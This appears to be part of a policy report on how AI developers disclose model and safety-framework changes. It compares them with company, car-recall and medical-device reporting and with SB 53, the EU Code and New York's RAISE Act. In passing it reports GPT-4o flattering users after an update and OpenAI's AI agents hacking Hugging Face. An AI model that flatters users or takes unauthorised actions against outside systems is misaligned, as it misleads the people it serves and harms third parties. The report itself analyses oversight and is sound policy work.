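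In June 2019, the FDA closed the programme and released its old data, about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. It also told doctors that it had received more than 41,000 reports about surgical staplers between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a higher risk class, so new ones now need FDA review before sale.

The makers had filed their reports with the regulator, but this did not help surgeons choosing a stapler, because the public record left most of the reports out. Giving a regulator access is therefore not enough when people rely on the public record. Even after the release, a report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how often surgeons used each stapler. As with software vulnerabilities, a high count may partly reflect widespread use or diligent reporting.

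### What voluntary AI release notes lack

| | US company filings | US car recalls | US medical devices | Voluntary AI release notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Fixed dates and listed events | A safety defect | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a correction that reduces a health risk | The developer's choice |
| Deadline | Four business days for most listed events | Five working days | Before release for major changes, ten working days for corrections | None |
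| Format | Prescribed sections | Defect, affected cars and remedy | Prescribed contents | Varies between companies and entries |
| Consequence of an omission | SEC action and lawsuits | Fines | Warning letters, seizures and court orders | Mainly criticism |
| Who can demand the evidence | SEC | NHTSA | FDA | Usually nobody outside the company |

The lack of a rule triggering disclosure matters most to anyone interpreting an AI developer's silence. A manufacturer that hides a reportable change risks a penalty, but an AI developer that leaves a comparable change out of its release notes has usually broken no rule. The developer's silence is therefore much weaker evidence that no such change occurred.

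Some of these features already appear in AI records, such as the change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card and the security advisories for Codex and Claude Code. But the companies choose these formats themselves and can drop them.

A useful reporting trigger for AI models would also be hard to write. The FDA can compare a changed device with the version it cleared for a stated medical use. A general chatbot has no such agreed specification, and almost any update will make it better at some things and worse at others. A rule could require a report whenever an update worsens the score on a fixed set of safety tests by more than a stated amount. It would catch declines only in behaviour the tests covered, so it would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

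Penalties can also make records harder to use. The average 10-K became about six times as long between 1995 and 2014, and companies that fear lawsuits have little reason to shorten it. If AI developers faced similar liability, they might publish hundreds of pages of warnings that few customers would read. Requiring them to state what had changed since the last version would help, because investors seem to miss fewer changes when companies make the comparison for them.

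## What AI law requires developers to publish about changes

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and to justify material changes to them. The European Union has similar rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. The two state laws cover only catastrophic risk, so neither would have required OpenAI to explain why an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users.

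### Changes to a safety framework

California's law, SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires such a company to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies.

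The law does not require developers to list what changed or to keep the old version online. It also allows a delay between changing a framework and publishing the change, so a company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new version on 5 June and publish that version on 1 July. The attorney general might argue that the old version still bound the company on 5 June, but the law's text does not settle this.

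In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, a broader category than catastrophic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Within five business days of approving an update, they must give the full text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

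New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's duty almost word for word, including the 30-day deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to the New York State Senate's copy, the act also adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may require developers to send it their frameworks, which would give the state a copy of each version.

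| | California (SB 53) | EU Code of Practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public receives | Modified framework and justification, within 30 days | A summary, where necessary | Modified framework and justification, within 30 days |
| Government receives | No separate copy | Full text with changelog, within five business days | A copy, if the new office requires one |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to comply with other laws | None in the AI Office's copy; safeguards and commercial secrets in the public summary | Same as California |
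| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, a developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Only each state's attorney general can seek the penalties in the table. New York's penalties would originally have been ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

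The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the EU penalty, which applies to breaches of the Act, not of the Code of Practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and 3% of its annual turnover would be $600 million.

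### Changes to a model

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report summarises the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a new system prompt or a short round of further training may not require a report.

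The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to update its report on a model if a change seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for answering questions. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This could apply to an update like the one Google made to Deep Think in February 2026.

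The AI Office also receives material that developers often keep private. A model report must include the system prompt and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. European officials may therefore be able to read system prompts that OpenAI and Google do not publish.

California also collects some information that the public cannot see. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All developers of models above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. California's summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

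### If a developer raises a testing threshold

Suppose a developer promises to test fully whether a new model can help with biological weapons whenever that model has at least twice the computing power of the last one it fully tested. The developer then raises the threshold to four times. These figures are invented.

| Model | Computing power | Tests under the old rule | Tests under the new rule |
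|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 3 | Yes | No |
| C | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 27 | Yes | No |

Of the three models after A, the developer would fully test one instead of three.

If the change is material, California would require the developer to publish the new framework and a justification. The developer might write only that it had "updated the testing trigger in light of experience". Nobody knows yet whether a court would accept such a brief justification. A reader with both versions would see that the number had risen from two to four, but someone with only the new version would not know it had changed. Neither reader would learn whether model B was already waiting for release. Model B's report might also contain little about biology, because SB 53 requires summaries only of the tests that the developer ran under its framework.

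Under the EU Code, the developer's changelog would have to describe how the threshold changed. A good entry would give the old and new numbers, but a developer might argue that "revised the testing trigger" is enough. The AI Office would have both texts and could compare them. The developer would still have to assess B after raising the threshold, because signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting any model on the market. They can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The public summary might not mention the change.

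New York would require nothing today. From January it would require the same publication as California.

### What developers have published

Anthropic wrote a separate document for these laws, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and published it on 19 December 2025. In it, the company promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which is slightly more than California requires. Zhu reproduces the changelog:

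| Version | Date | Main changes, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four categories and added early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again, to match the Responsible Scaling Policy |

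Anthropic gives a reason in each entry, such as to "better reflect the underlying threat model", but does not state in any of them whether a threshold went up or down. It has also withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts the document. This closely resembles the invented example. Anthropic issued version 1.2 the day before it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so readers have good reason to ask which way the thresholds moved. The date does not show that Anthropic relaxed them, since a company might also tighten or clarify its thresholds before a major launch. For version 2, readers can at least look for the matching change in the redline of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

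Gallagher criticises Anthropic for putting its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy, while the framework it wrote to comply with the law defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. This matters because a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its legally required framework. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, so the attorney general might still have a case if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy.

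At least one set of promises now appears only in the compliance framework. Anthropic's old policy included plans for sampling-based security audits and regular tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped them, and Zhu found the closest surviving text in the compliance framework, which says that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". This wording is much vaguer, though the promise may now be easier to enforce.

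The other leading developers have complied in different ways:

- OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Zhu found only one version, and no new version of the Preparedness Framework since April 2025.
- Google DeepMind put a six-item list of changes inside its framework of 17 April 2026.
- Meta put a seven-item change log in an appendix to its framework of 7 April 2026. It had declined to sign the EU Code in July 2025.
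- xAI revised its framework on 30 June 2026, and Zhu found no account of the changes.

xAI's revision is the hardest to reconcile with California's law. The company removed its numerical limit on dishonesty, which is difficult to describe as immaterial, and SB 53 requires a published justification for a material modification. Unless xAI published one that Zhu missed, it either judged all 44 changes immaterial or broke the law. xAI also signed the EU Code's safety chapter, which requires a changelog, but it could have met that duty by sending one only to the AI Office.

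The laws can also encourage developers to do the minimum. Microsoft switched from six-monthly to yearly reviews of its framework "to align with regulatory obligations", and a year is the longest interval that SB 53 and the Code allow. There is also no sign so far that SB 53 has made developers' accounts more complete. Zhu's strict silent revision rate was 60% for three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for five afterwards.

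### The allegation against OpenAI

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI rejected this reading of the framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had tried to clarify the framework's ambiguous wording in the safety report it released with the model.

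That report also provides some evidence against OpenAI. Gallagher notes that OpenAI describes itself in the introduction as "activating associated safeguards" but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The admission makes it less likely that OpenAI was trying to hide the discrepancy, but it does not show that the company complied.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant in February. The clarification OpenAI published with the model is weak evidence of that meaning, because by then the company had a product to release. If the clarification changed the requirement, OpenAI might also have needed to publish a modified framework and a justification.

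No official action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known. California has acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on 15 November, and in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) it accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims. These are allegations, and they do not settle whether the Codex launch broke the law.

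The Hugging Face incident also exposed a weakness in SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The rules probably didn't cover the incident because most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe.

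### Requiring a list of every change

Zhu proposes that developers be required to list every material change and its direction, arguing that current laws require the wrong document. The justification they require explains why a framework changed, but readers first need to know what changed.

For the invented example, a useful entry might read: "Full biological testing now begins at four times the computing power of the last tested model, up from two times. This weakens the requirement." This short entry would give readers the main fact, which a vague justification could leave out.

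Writing such a list seems to require little work. The eight revisions with a published account contained 49 material changes on average, and the largest, Anthropic's version 3.0, contained 86. At 40 words each, a list of those 86 would take about 3,400 words, roughly a quarter of the length of the account Anthropic published. A language model could draft the list, since Zhu's model coders agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment. If a staff member then spent 15 minutes checking each entry, checking all 86 would take less than three working days.

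The legal risk may be greater, because a company that labels its own change "weakened" gives critics and opposing lawyers a convenient quotation. It might respond by writing fewer or vaguer commitments, which would also shorten its future lists. The rule would also need to let developers record a change as mixed and describe both effects, because about 18% of the changes that Zhu traced to existing commitments strengthened them in one way and weakened them in another.

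A developer could also comply with Zhu's proposal only in form. Zhu would accept a redline, but a redline does not show which edits are material or whether they weaken a commitment, so accepting one alone would undermine the purpose of the duty. A stricter rule could require developers to publish the old and new wording of each commitment and state whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Developers could still dispute what is material, so the law would have to define the term, perhaps using Zhu's six criteria.

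SB 53 already bans misleading statements. If a developer published a list of changes that it described as complete but left out a serious weakening, the attorney general could argue that the list was misleading. That argument is harder to make about a vague justification, because the developer never claimed to cover everything.

A simpler duty would be to keep every superseded version online. This costs almost nothing and requires no judgement about which changes are material. Outsiders could then compare versions themselves, which they cannot do with Anthropic's compliance framework. This would be the better first step, although busy readers would still benefit from a list of changes.

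Neither duty would dictate what a framework contains, which may make both acceptable to people such as Dean Ball. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

### What outside auditors could check

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes the accord as self-regulatory. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

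If these auditors get access to internal records, they could check what public documents don't show, such as whether a developer finished its safety tests before a release, or approved a weaker threshold after a model had crossed the old one. They could compare a public system prompt with the one in use, which would have helped when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions missing from its public repository. They could also read drafts of a changelog to see whether anyone had removed unfavourable entries before publication.

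Auditors could also estimate how much the public record leaves out. Readers can count the changes that a developer publishes, but they do not know how many it made. An auditor could draw 60 safety-relevant changes at random from internal logs and look for each one in the public record. If at least 5% of all such changes were missing from the record, the chance of finding all 60 there would be at most:

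0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

A sample with no omissions would therefore be good evidence that the developer publishes nearly all of these changes, provided its internal logs are complete. Auditors cannot sample a change that nobody logged, such as OpenAI's accidental cut to ChatGPT's thinking time before the company noticed it.

How much readers benefit will depend on what the auditors may examine and publish. The auditors have a reason to avoid harsh conclusions because the companies choose and pay them. They must also be in place a month before the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

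Gallagher warns that an audit is only as demanding as the standard it applies. She argues that an auditor who asked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably say yes, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Financial auditors, by contrast, check companies against accounting rules written by an independent board. New York legislators have proposed changes in this direction. One State Senate bill concerns outside verification that developers follow their frameworks, and another, which the New York State Senate (2026) received in May, would set minimum standards for what the frameworks contain.
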